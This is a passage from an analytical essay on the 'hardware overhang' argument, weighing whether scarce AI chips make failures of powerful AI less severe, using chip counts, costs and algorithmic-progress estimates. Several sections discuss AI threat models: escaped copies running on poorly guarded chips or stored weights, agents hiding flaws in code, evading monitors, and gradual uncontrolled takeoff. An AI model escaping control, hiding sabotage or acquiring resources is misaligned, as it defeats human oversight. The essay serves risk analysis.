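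Owners do move chips from one job to another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. Newman attributes the deal to xAI having too little use for the site. The biggest companies have larger reserves of chips that they use for other work. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers, and its own AI lab shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Meta, by outside estimates, split its chips about evenly in mid-2025 between advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

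The price of the Colossus deal suggests when a shortage would stop owners from moving chips. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is at most about $50,000 a year for each H100. If a copy of some future system needs 10 H100s, running it would cost up to $500,000 a year. A company might well pay that for an AI that does the work of an excellent researcher day and night, and would outbid many of today's customers. If a copy needs 1,000 H100s, it would cost up to $50 million a year, and few copies would be worth running. High rents therefore limit the number of copies mainly when C is large, in which case hardware is scarce relative to need anyway.

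Only part of the reserve is usable. Cloud companies have contracts to serve their customers, a single very large system needs fast connections between its chips, and chips designed for today's models might run a very different kind of AI badly. An R calculated from the world's whole stock is therefore an upper bound. But a developer could much more easily redirect the chips it already uses for its own products.

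Newman's essay, whose title might suggest that an overhang has now gone, uses the word for the untapped resources of the years before ChatGPT, such as an industry that made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. That overhang shrank as companies turned the industry over to AI and filled data centres with AI chips. Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, so the world could run a thousand times as many copies of any given system even as his overhang shrank.

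The thousandfold figure may be too high. Newman also says that capacity doubles every seven months, which would give only about 170-fold growth over the same period. If both figures are right, growth must have been much faster at the start. The essay mostly compiles other people's estimates, and it gives no reason to think R is low. Its most useful part explains why supply may soon grow more slowly, since a factory can switch from game chips to AI chips only once.

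### The same claim every year

As long as the supply of hardware keeps growing, hardware is scarcer now than it will be later. This was true in 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg spoke in Munich, and is still true in 2026. But the claim only compares the present with the future, so it can stay true long after hardware has stopped limiting anything important.

As an example, the table uses Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's hardware to show how many copies OpenAI could have run of two hypothetical systems, one needing 1,000 H100s per copy and the other 10. The last row assumes another year of fourfold growth, which Epoch thinks is likely.

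| End of year | H100 equivalents | Copies at 1,000 each | Copies at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| 2026 | 6.8 million | 6,800 | 680,000 |

For the system that needs 1,000 H100s, the argument for hurrying at the end of 2023 could be that it was better to face 100 copies then than 400 a year later. Two years later, the same argument would favor 1,700 copies over 6,800. The ratio is the same, but the argument seems much weaker. A company might manage to check the work of 100 copies closely, but if it can't keep track of 1,700, avoiding 6,800 helps little.

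The value of hurrying also depends on how fast supply will grow during the delay. Waiting a year multiplies R by three or four while H grows three- or fourfold a year, but by only 1.4 if growth slows to 40%. The argument is therefore strongest just before a big build-out, when R is low and about to rise steeply, which fits the start of 2022 better than late 2026. Two more years of tripling would still raise R ninefold, and that could matter a good deal if C turns out to be very large. If memory and factory limits then slow growth, this reason for hurrying will weaken further.

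### OpenAI's argument and its chip plans

The best-known use of the argument by an AI company is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. OpenAI considered four combinations of AGI's arrival (soon or late) and takeoff speed (slow or fast), and reported that many of its staff thought "soon and slow" was the safest.

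The document gave two reasons for preferring AGI soon, which the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to be more likely to produce a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". It also suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models.

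Some readers doubted from the start that the company would act on such statements. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's document to an imaginary ExxonMobil announcement that is full of concern about the climate and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he wanted to keep small. He argued that if human-level AI takes nearly all the computing power anyone can assemble, a shortage of chips will slow progress beyond it. More chips would make AGI arrive sooner and takeoff faster. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise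 the $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the plan removed the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. In his view, a company can't credibly cite the danger of an overhang as its reason to hurry while trying to multiply investment in hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, went further and called Altman's 2023 argument an excuse that his rush to build hardware had shown to be hollow. They see it as an example of AI executives using any argument that lets them race ahead.

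Altman dismissed critics of the chip plan, writing that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). In September 2024 he made the case for more hardware more fully, arguing that unless computing became cheap and abundant, AI would be a limited resource that countries fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Later, when a podcast host asked about OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments to suppliers, he talked about how much computing AI would need to discover new science and cure disease, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*. These are reasons for wanting more chips, but they don't answer Lovely's question, because AI could be widely available and good at science and still take off faster with more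 hardware.

A defender of OpenAI could give a better reply. An overhang builds up when hardware accumulates and nobody uses it for advanced AI. If the world neglected AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two and a half years, hardware that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion. The first group to take AI seriously could jump many levels of hardware at once. If developers instead use every new chip as soon as it is made, they find out what AI can do at each level of hardware before they reach the next. On this view, a steady build-out leaves no idle hardware for a breakthrough to use.

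In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a reason to think developers would find a use for that many chips. GPT-3 cost about $4 million to train and GPT-4 about $100 million. He assumed each generation would cost about 30 times as much as the last, and estimated $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. On those estimates, the next few models would need roughly $7 trillion of chips.

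The reply is a good answer to the fear that somebody will suddenly discover what years of unused hardware can do. It is a much weaker reason to expect R to stay low, because chips used to train a model can run copies of it afterward. R at the end of training rises in proportion to model size, so if the next model used 30 times the training compute on a cluster 30 times as large, R would rise about 5.5-fold (the square root of 30), even if no chip were ever idle.

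Chip factories also take years to build. If AGI arrives before the new factories open, they won't have sped up its arrival, and their chips will come during takeoff, when extra hardware speeds up AI progress most. Someone who wanted AGI early because hardware was scarce would have little reason to pay for those factories in advance.

Lovely and Mowshowitz seem right that the chip plans work against the reason OpenAI gave in 2023. It is harder to know whether OpenAI ever meant it. Altman may have changed his mind, or may have come to think wide access to AI matters more than a slower takeoff. The 2023 statement also said that coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, and that reason doesn't depend on the number of chips.

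## Does scarce hardware make a failure less severe?

Even if hardware is scarcer now, relative to what a dangerous AI needs, than it will be later, the case for hurrying depends on two further claims: that the surplus of hardware determines how many copies can run and how fast (premise 2), and that a smaller surplus makes failures milder and easier to correct (premise 3). Scarce hardware could limit harm by allowing fewer copies, slower thinking or less search before each decision. It could also leave an escaped copy with few machines to run on, or tie the AI to a site so large that people can easily find it and switch it off.

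### Fewer copies

Some harms take a lot of work. Breaking into thousands of companies, or doing more AI research than all human researchers combined, would keep many copies of an AI busy for a long time. If there is only enough hardware to run ten copies, the job may take so long that somebody notices and stops it.

But a single act can also do great harm. One copy might give a terrorist the missing step in making a pathogen, and doing so might take no more computing than answering a question about cooking. Having fewer copies makes such acts rarer but no less harmful.

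Suppose each copy of an AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of doing something disastrous, and the copies fail independently. With 30,000 copies, we should expect a disaster about every three days. With 100 copies, we should expect one about every 1,000 days, so people would have almost three years to find the fault. But the copies may not fail independently. They all have the same weights, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause them all to fail at once. More copies would then make a disaster larger rather than more frequent.

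The number of copies also affects how closely people can supervise them. Anthropic published figures on its AI agents in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, which passed about 50 of them on to people.

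If there were only 100 agents and the system flagged their work at the same rate, it would flag about 330 transcripts a week, and a few people could read them all. This is probably the best evidence for premise 3, since people can correct a failure only if somebody notices it.

However, monitoring also needs chips, and a developer that is short of them might be tempted to cut back on it. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

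Premise 2 also needs qualifying because output may not rise in proportion to the number of copies. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay predicting a gradual transition to advanced AI, points out that human engineering projects get diminishing returns from extra workers and that some tasks can't be divided. If the same is true of AI, cutting a thousand copies to one would reduce output by much less than a factor of a thousand.

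### Slower thinking and less search

Speed matters when people and an AI are racing each other. At 10 tokens a second, an AI needs 200 seconds to write a program of 2,000 tokens. At 1 token a second it needs more than half an hour, which gives a security team a better chance of shutting out an AI that is breaking into a network. Slowness helps much less when nobody knows anything is wrong, because an AI that hides flaws in the code it writes may have months before anyone looks.

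Scarce hardware may not slow each copy much. A language model normally produces its tokens in order, and each one depends on those before it. Spreading a copy over more chips shortens the time per token only up to a point, after which the chips spend most of their time passing data to each other. A developer with a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies, but can't run one copy anywhere near a thousand times as fast. So premise 2 is more convincing about the number of copies than about their speed.

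Search means considering many options before acting. A chess program examines many positions before it moves, and a language model can reason at length or make several attempts at a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

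Astra settled three more conjectures in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. So somebody who could afford only $300 of computing per conjecture would have got two results instead of five.

More search often failed to help, though. Astra's prices were about twice what Adamczewski and Bloom had assumed, so each attempt that exhausted its budget had actually spent $545 to $572. Across all its runs, including the main test, Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and settled none.

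Scarce hardware therefore prevents some achievements at the edge of an AI's ability, such as a new weapon design that takes weeks of trial and error, but makes little difference to what the AI does easily. For example, Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, one of which cost $47. Searching less could even make accidents more likely, since an AI that considers fewer options may overlook a harmful side effect.

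### Places for an escaped copy to run

An AI that copies its weights to computers outside its developer's control needs hardware there. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk expresses scepticism about rapid self-improvement, but suggests that a human-level AI able to spread copies of itself over the Internet might take control of human infrastructure without improving itself. One good way to spread would be to become a useful product that people choose to install.

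If a copy of an AI system needs 100,000 well-connected chips, only a handful of sites could run it, and their owners would probably notice. If it needs 16, the servers of a medium-sized company might be enough. Suppose 1% of the 20 million or so H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are badly guarded or available to anyone who can pay. That is 200,000 chips, enough for 12,500 copies at 16 chips each. The 1% is only a guess, but even a hundredth of it would be enough for 125 copies.

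An escaped copy of an AI model would have to earn or steal the money to rent chips. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay for xAI's Colossus chips, 16 H100s cost up to $800,000 a year. High rents would limit how fast the copies could multiply, but they wouldn't stop a single copy from doing harm in its first hour.

A thief or an escaped AI can also store the weights on an ordinary disk until hardware is cheaper.

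### Large sites that people can switch off

An AI that fills a large data centre is easy to locate, and cutting the power would stop it. A shutdown would help with a failure that develops over several days and needs the AI to keep working, such as a long cyberattack. It would not help if the AI had already sent a weapon design to someone, or if nobody had noticed the failure.

It is also easier to find a data centre than to find out what its chips are doing. From the road, a data centre running a dangerous AI looks much like one running an AI that answers customers' questions. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports a similar concession from Anthropic, that AI training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

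The owner of a large site may also lose thousands of customers by switching it off, so it will probably want strong evidence before it acts. If the AI can run on 16 chips, there may be no large site to find. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which together use roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

### What is left over when training ends

All these limits are strong if one copy needs most of the developer's hardware, but they weaken as that share falls. The main objection to premises 2 and 3 is that an AI system trained on a large cluster needs only a small part of it to run.

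The following example uses invented but plausible numbers for a large model. It assumes that

- training takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days;
- the model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses to produce any one token;
- each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition;
- one copy produces a single stream of 10 tokens a second, or about seven words, which is faster than most people read.

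A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs

5 × 10^26 / 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the cluster generated text at the same rate of computing, it would produce

5.8 × 10^19 / 2 × 10^11 ≈ 290 million tokens per second.

That is 29 million streams at 10 tokens a second. The overhang ratio R would be 29 million on the day training ended, without the developer buying or renting any more chips.

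The real number would be lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. They spend much of their time fetching the weights and the earlier part of each conversation from memory. If they run at a tenth of their training rate, R falls to 2.9 million.

The model might also be larger. Training usually takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, so the budget in the example would train the model on about 830 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. A real developer would probably build a bigger model or spend much of the budget on learning by trial and error. With 1 trillion active parameters and the lower rate of computing, R would be 290,000.

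The two rules of thumb help explain why the gap is so large. Training on a token takes 6 FLOP per parameter, and generating one takes 2. So a cluster that trains a model on a body of text in 100 days could generate three times that much text in the next 100, if it ran equally efficiently. The training text is more than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, so the cluster could run a very large number of copies of the model at once.

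One copy of the model needs only a small fraction of the cluster. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, the cluster in the example has about 145,000 of them. Suppose the original model has 1 trillion weights and uses 100 billion of them for each token. At one byte per weight, the whole model needs a terabyte of memory, which 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each can provide. Two standard servers, with 16 chips between them, could therefore hold it, and they make up about 1/9,000 of the cluster.

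This is very different from the assumption in *Why early singularities are softer* that the first human-level AI would need nearly all of its makers' hardware to run. That assumption makes sense if people write an AI's program and then look for a machine big enough to run it. But a trained model needs the most hardware during training, so hardware can limit a developer until training ends and be plentiful immediately afterward.

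So premise 1 can be true even if R is not small. A developer that hurries to train its model while chips are scarce may still end up with hundreds of thousands of copies, in which case premise 3 would have much less support.

### Systems that need more computing to do their best

A defender of the argument can reply that a single stream of 10 tokens a second is too small a unit. The best results now often come from systems that reason for hours, hand parts of the work to other agents and make several attempts. If a top-quality copy needs as much computing power as a thousand ordinary streams, R is a thousand times smaller.

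The Erdős experiments give a rough idea of the cost of running an agent. In the main test, Astra's two solutions cost $218 for 15 hours and $247 for 16 hours, or about $15 an hour. At the price of the Colossus deal, $15 pays for about two and a half H100s for an hour. Astra may have used fewer chips, since OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit, or more if OpenAI gets its chips more cheaply. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for about 650,000 agents of this kind if it used them for nothing else. Even if each agent needed 10 H100s, OpenAI could run 170,000.

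However, it might be fairer to count the whole effort needed to get a result, including the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that reaching the five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. Running all those attempts in a single week would have required about 230 H100s. OpenAI's hardware could support about 7,400 efforts of that size at once, or about 74 if an important discovery took a hundred times as much computing.

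Some of the best results may well take that much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the same problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. OpenAI solved many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they got their most impressive results, so outsiders can't easily tell how many top-quality copies those companies could run.

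The number of copies therefore depends on how well they have to perform. The same chips could run a few dozen enormous research efforts or several hundred thousand ordinary agents. Scarcity gives some protection against failures that only the enormous efforts could cause, such as the invention of a new kind of weapon, but much less against failures that need many ordinary agents.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents are useful evidence because they actually ran, on one platform at one company, in a year when customers were complaining about a shortage of chips. The 2.9 million streams in the example would shrink to 30,000 agents only if each agent used as much computing as about a hundred streams. Heavy use of inference compute can clearly reduce R a good deal, but it hasn't brought R anywhere near 1.

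### Could one large system end the scarcity?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have an objection that applies even if R is 1. On If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an AI that takes up a significant share of the world's computing power. They argue that this one system might be smart enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

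The objection rests on the idea that intelligence has thresholds, so a fairly small improvement can make new abilities possible. The analogy is the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence, which was gradual from a human point of view but quick by the standards of evolution. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was quicker still. Both happened too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, AI could improve without any sudden jump and still go from harmless to unstoppable faster than people can respond.

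Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could become much more efficient. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about 100 watts. At that rate, the 1,037 megawatts at Anthropic's New Carlisle site would be enough for about 10 million people. Nobody knows whether AI can get close to the efficiency of a brain, but the objection doesn't depend on that, because a thousandfold improvement would be enough to run a thousand copies on the hardware that now runs one.

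Someone who expects gradual change can answer that single discoveries rarely make so much difference. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might halve the error rate on a task, which is valuable but far from a thousandfold gain. Its closest example of one step that transformed a country's position is acquiring nuclear weapons, which it says may be an outlier. The essay dates from 2014 and was last updated in 2019, so it doesn't cover anything AI systems have discovered since.

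One system would also be competing with everyone else who is looking for better algorithms. The essay treats an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human as equal to 10,000 engineers, assuming that output rises in proportion to speed, and expects far more than 10,000 people to be developing AI by then. A single copy working at human speed would add almost nothing. To end the scarcity by itself, the large system would have to outperform most of the field combined, not just any one person in it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI filling a whole data centre might do so. The essay partly concedes this point too, calling the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them perhaps the strongest arguments for a fast takeoff.

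The defender's most promising answer is that weaker AIs will come first. They will already have found the easier improvements, and they can help people defend themselves. Many of them would already be working for the potential victims of the first very powerful AI. The essay's example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", when an automatic circuit breaker stopped a chain of trades that was moving too fast for people to follow.

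This answer assumes that people can see the threshold coming. The essay expects developers to notice any important improvement because they follow their systems' performance so closely. Recent evidence suggests that this is harder than the essay expects. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, found disagreement about how likely AI is to speed up AI research dramatically, and called automated research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the assessment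 was published, so other people had even less evidence to judge from.

Gradual change doesn't guarantee that people can correct a failure, either. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, many uncontrolled takeoffs would probably be slow. Machines could become valuable trading partners, then put people out of business, and then gain political influence, with no single day when it was obvious that somebody should switch them off. Premise 3 holds only if people notice failures and are willing to act on them, and having few chips at the start doesn't ensure either condition.

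The defender has a stronger argument about chip designs. Even a brilliant design needs a factory, and a major factory upgrade takes about two years. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's similar point that even an AI able to improve itself can't speed up some things, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use. But a developer with better algorithms doesn't have to wait for a factory, and can run the extra copies as soon as the new version works.

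## Can better algorithms make scarce hardware sufficient?

The main objection to the argument from scarce hardware is that better algorithms reduce C, the hardware that one copy of a powerful AI needs. Advancing AI software largely means improving algorithms, so a policy of doing so while chips are scarce weakens the protection it relies on by reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

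### How long the scarcity lasts

Suppose governments froze the world's stock of AI chips, and a new system needed a whole data centre of 100,000 chips to run one copy. The owner's overhang ratio, R = H/C, is 1. If better algorithms divide C by g every year, then after t years

R = g^t.

The table uses four values of g, all of them published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain | R after two years | Chips per copy after two years | Years until R reaches 1,000 |
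|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9 | 11,100 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 36 | 2,800 | 3.9 |
| 16x | 256 | 390 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 3,600 | 28 | 1.7 |

At the highest rate, better algorithms would let a system that filled a data centre run on four ordinary servers two years later, without any new chips.

A defender can fairly answer that algorithms improve anyway, and that hurrying only moves the improvements to an earlier date, when there are fewer chips. We can calculate how much this helps. Suppose the world's stock of chips triples every year, as it roughly did in 2025, and C falls threefold a year. If hurrying brings powerful AI forward by two years, R on arrival is a ninth of what it would otherwise have been. But R then rises ninefold a year, because chips and algorithms are both improving, so after one year it reaches the level at which the later AI would have started.

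In this example, people lose two years of preparation and gain one year with fewer copies. Under the condition v × G > T, hurrying helps only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Faster algorithmic progress raises this threshold. If C falls tenfold a year, the gain shrinks to about eight months and v has to exceed 3. If it falls sixtyfold, the gain is about five months and v has to be nearly 5.

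### Measuring the rate

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts this and other earlier estimates.

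The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who analysed hundreds of models. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times as efficient each year. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers' budgets also grew over those years, so it is hard to tell whether bigger budgets or better algorithms improved the models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, another researcher has argued that correcting for this statistical problem could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

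*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer data and a different method. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to be informative, so no single one covers many years. The paper combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, chosen so that a model should score about 50% on a benchmark when the two ratings are equal.

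It then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, because a developer trains these with nearly the same methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

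e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate is fragile because k is in the denominator of an exponent. It is about 4 with the k from Llama 2 and about 20 with the k from Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues got about 9 when they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones. They also assumed that k is constant, but did not have enough data to test this.

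The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI development. Using a simpler method, it identifies the models that set a new record for the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability, and measures how fast that record falls. Across models released between 2023 and 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the writer trusted most was nearly 60-fold. The writer's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

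These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to do something falls after someone first does it. Catching up may well be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the original. The catch-up rate is more relevant if the worry is that a smaller company or a hostile state will reproduce a dangerous system.

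The post's method is noisy because some of its lines run through only two or three models. The yearly rate ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across capability levels. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the December 2025 paper, argued in the comments that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high results. The writer removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. For the next year, he forecast a fall of about 13-fold on the post's measure, while the writer forecast 20-fold.

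Epoch AI reviewed the literature and guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year across all of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense. This makes little difference to the argument from scarce hardware, since better data also lets people do more with the same chips. Tenfold seems a reasonable working figure for catch-up, though an estimate of 5 or 20 would be hard to refute.

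### Gains that need large computers

A defender of the argument could reply that many of these gains may be available only to people who already have a lot of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the changes they tested individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer design behind today's language models, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

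They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. At a more demanding level of performance, the advantage was 29-fold. Extrapolating the trend gave 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and, after adjusting for how developers first scaled up Transformers, 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a large budget between model size and data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling.

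Better algorithms helped groups with very small budgets much less. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from better chips. If future progress works the same way, scarce hardware will limit small groups for longer than we would expect from the headline rates.

This reply has some merit, but the amounts of compute are not very large by today's standards. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second finishes 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. At that rate, 100 H100s could complete the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under four days. Many companies could therefore already get the full 352-fold gain.

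The evidence is also thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 result extends a trend to a vastly larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not include gains from better data in their total or study reasoning models. Epoch AI observes that AI models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale.

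### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run?

All these rates are for training, but C is the hardware needed to run one copy. The compute needed for training and for running are related, because a smaller model needs less of both, but they do not fall at the same speed.

If researchers use better algorithms to get the same ability from a smaller model trained on proportionally less data, the compute needed to run the model falls only as the square root of the compute needed to train it, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as on model size. Two years of progress would then multiply R by 3, 6, 16 or 60, instead of the 9, 36, 256 or 3,600 in the table. This is only a rule of thumb. Developers can make the compute needed to run a model fall faster by training a small model on much more data relative to its size, and they can increase it by having the model reason for longer.

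The MIRI post gives an example of the difference, comparing two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

Published estimates of how fast running costs are falling vary widely. By the same post's calculation, the price per token at a given level of capability fell about 82-fold a year on a weighted average, or 37-fold on the median. The post also cites an OpenAI estimate of 40-fold, and Epoch estimates of 9-, 40- and 900-fold for three levels of capability. But price per token is misleading if newer models need more tokens for the same task. *Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and others, accounted for the number of tokens and found that the cost of a given benchmark result fell 5- to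 10-fold a year. Epoch more recently estimated that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and because companies cut their profit margins, neither of which changes how many chips a copy needs. Gundlach and others tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which many companies can offer, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. This is probably the closest available estimate of how fast C is falling, and matches the slowest row of the table. If it is right, scarcity lasts longer than the estimates for training suggest.

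*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates of yearly progress: Epoch's older estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure from *Price of Progress*. Epoch's figure is for training models and the *Price of Progress* figure is for running them, so their agreement does little to confirm either.

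### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess provides a longer record of how much performance better software can get from old machines. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. hippke tested how little hardware Stockfish 8, a strong traditional chess program, would have needed to match Deep Blue's play.

To estimate how well Stockfish would play on old computers without using one, hippke had it play about 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself, limiting how many positions it could examine. The experiment then used old speed tests to identify which machines could have examined that many positions in a tournament game. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's, at 68 million instructions a second. An Intel 486 from 1994 could run about 70 million. At its widest, the gap between the old programs and Stockfish was equivalent to 100 to 1,000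 times more computing power, or a little over ten years of hardware improvement.

In chess, then, C fell a long way after the hardware was already on people's desks.

The result has two limits that matter for AI. First, the gap narrowed on even slower machines, since a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm, and hippke doubted that future programs would save much more than a factor of 1,000. Second, programs based on neural networks did worse on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000, and some old machines could not have run its network at all. hippke held memory constant in the tests, although old computers had much less of it. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so memory may keep C above a certain level however good the algorithms become.

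*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed testing old and new programs on both old and new hardware. If modern programs were better mostly because they were adapted to bigger machines, they should lose their advantage on small ones, much as the Transformer does at small scale. hippke's results suggest that they lose it only on very slow machines.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up by the same writer, made the reverse comparison. A program from the early 1990s lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern one, so the difference could not be measured. The writer then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only 8 times as fast. Software therefore accounted for 50 to 70% of the improvement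 in rating over those years, at least in fast games. But a 32-fold gain in eight years is only about 1.5-fold a year, half the lowest rate in the table. Better chess software can replace a great deal of hardware, but this can take decades.

### Can researchers find better algorithms without many chips?

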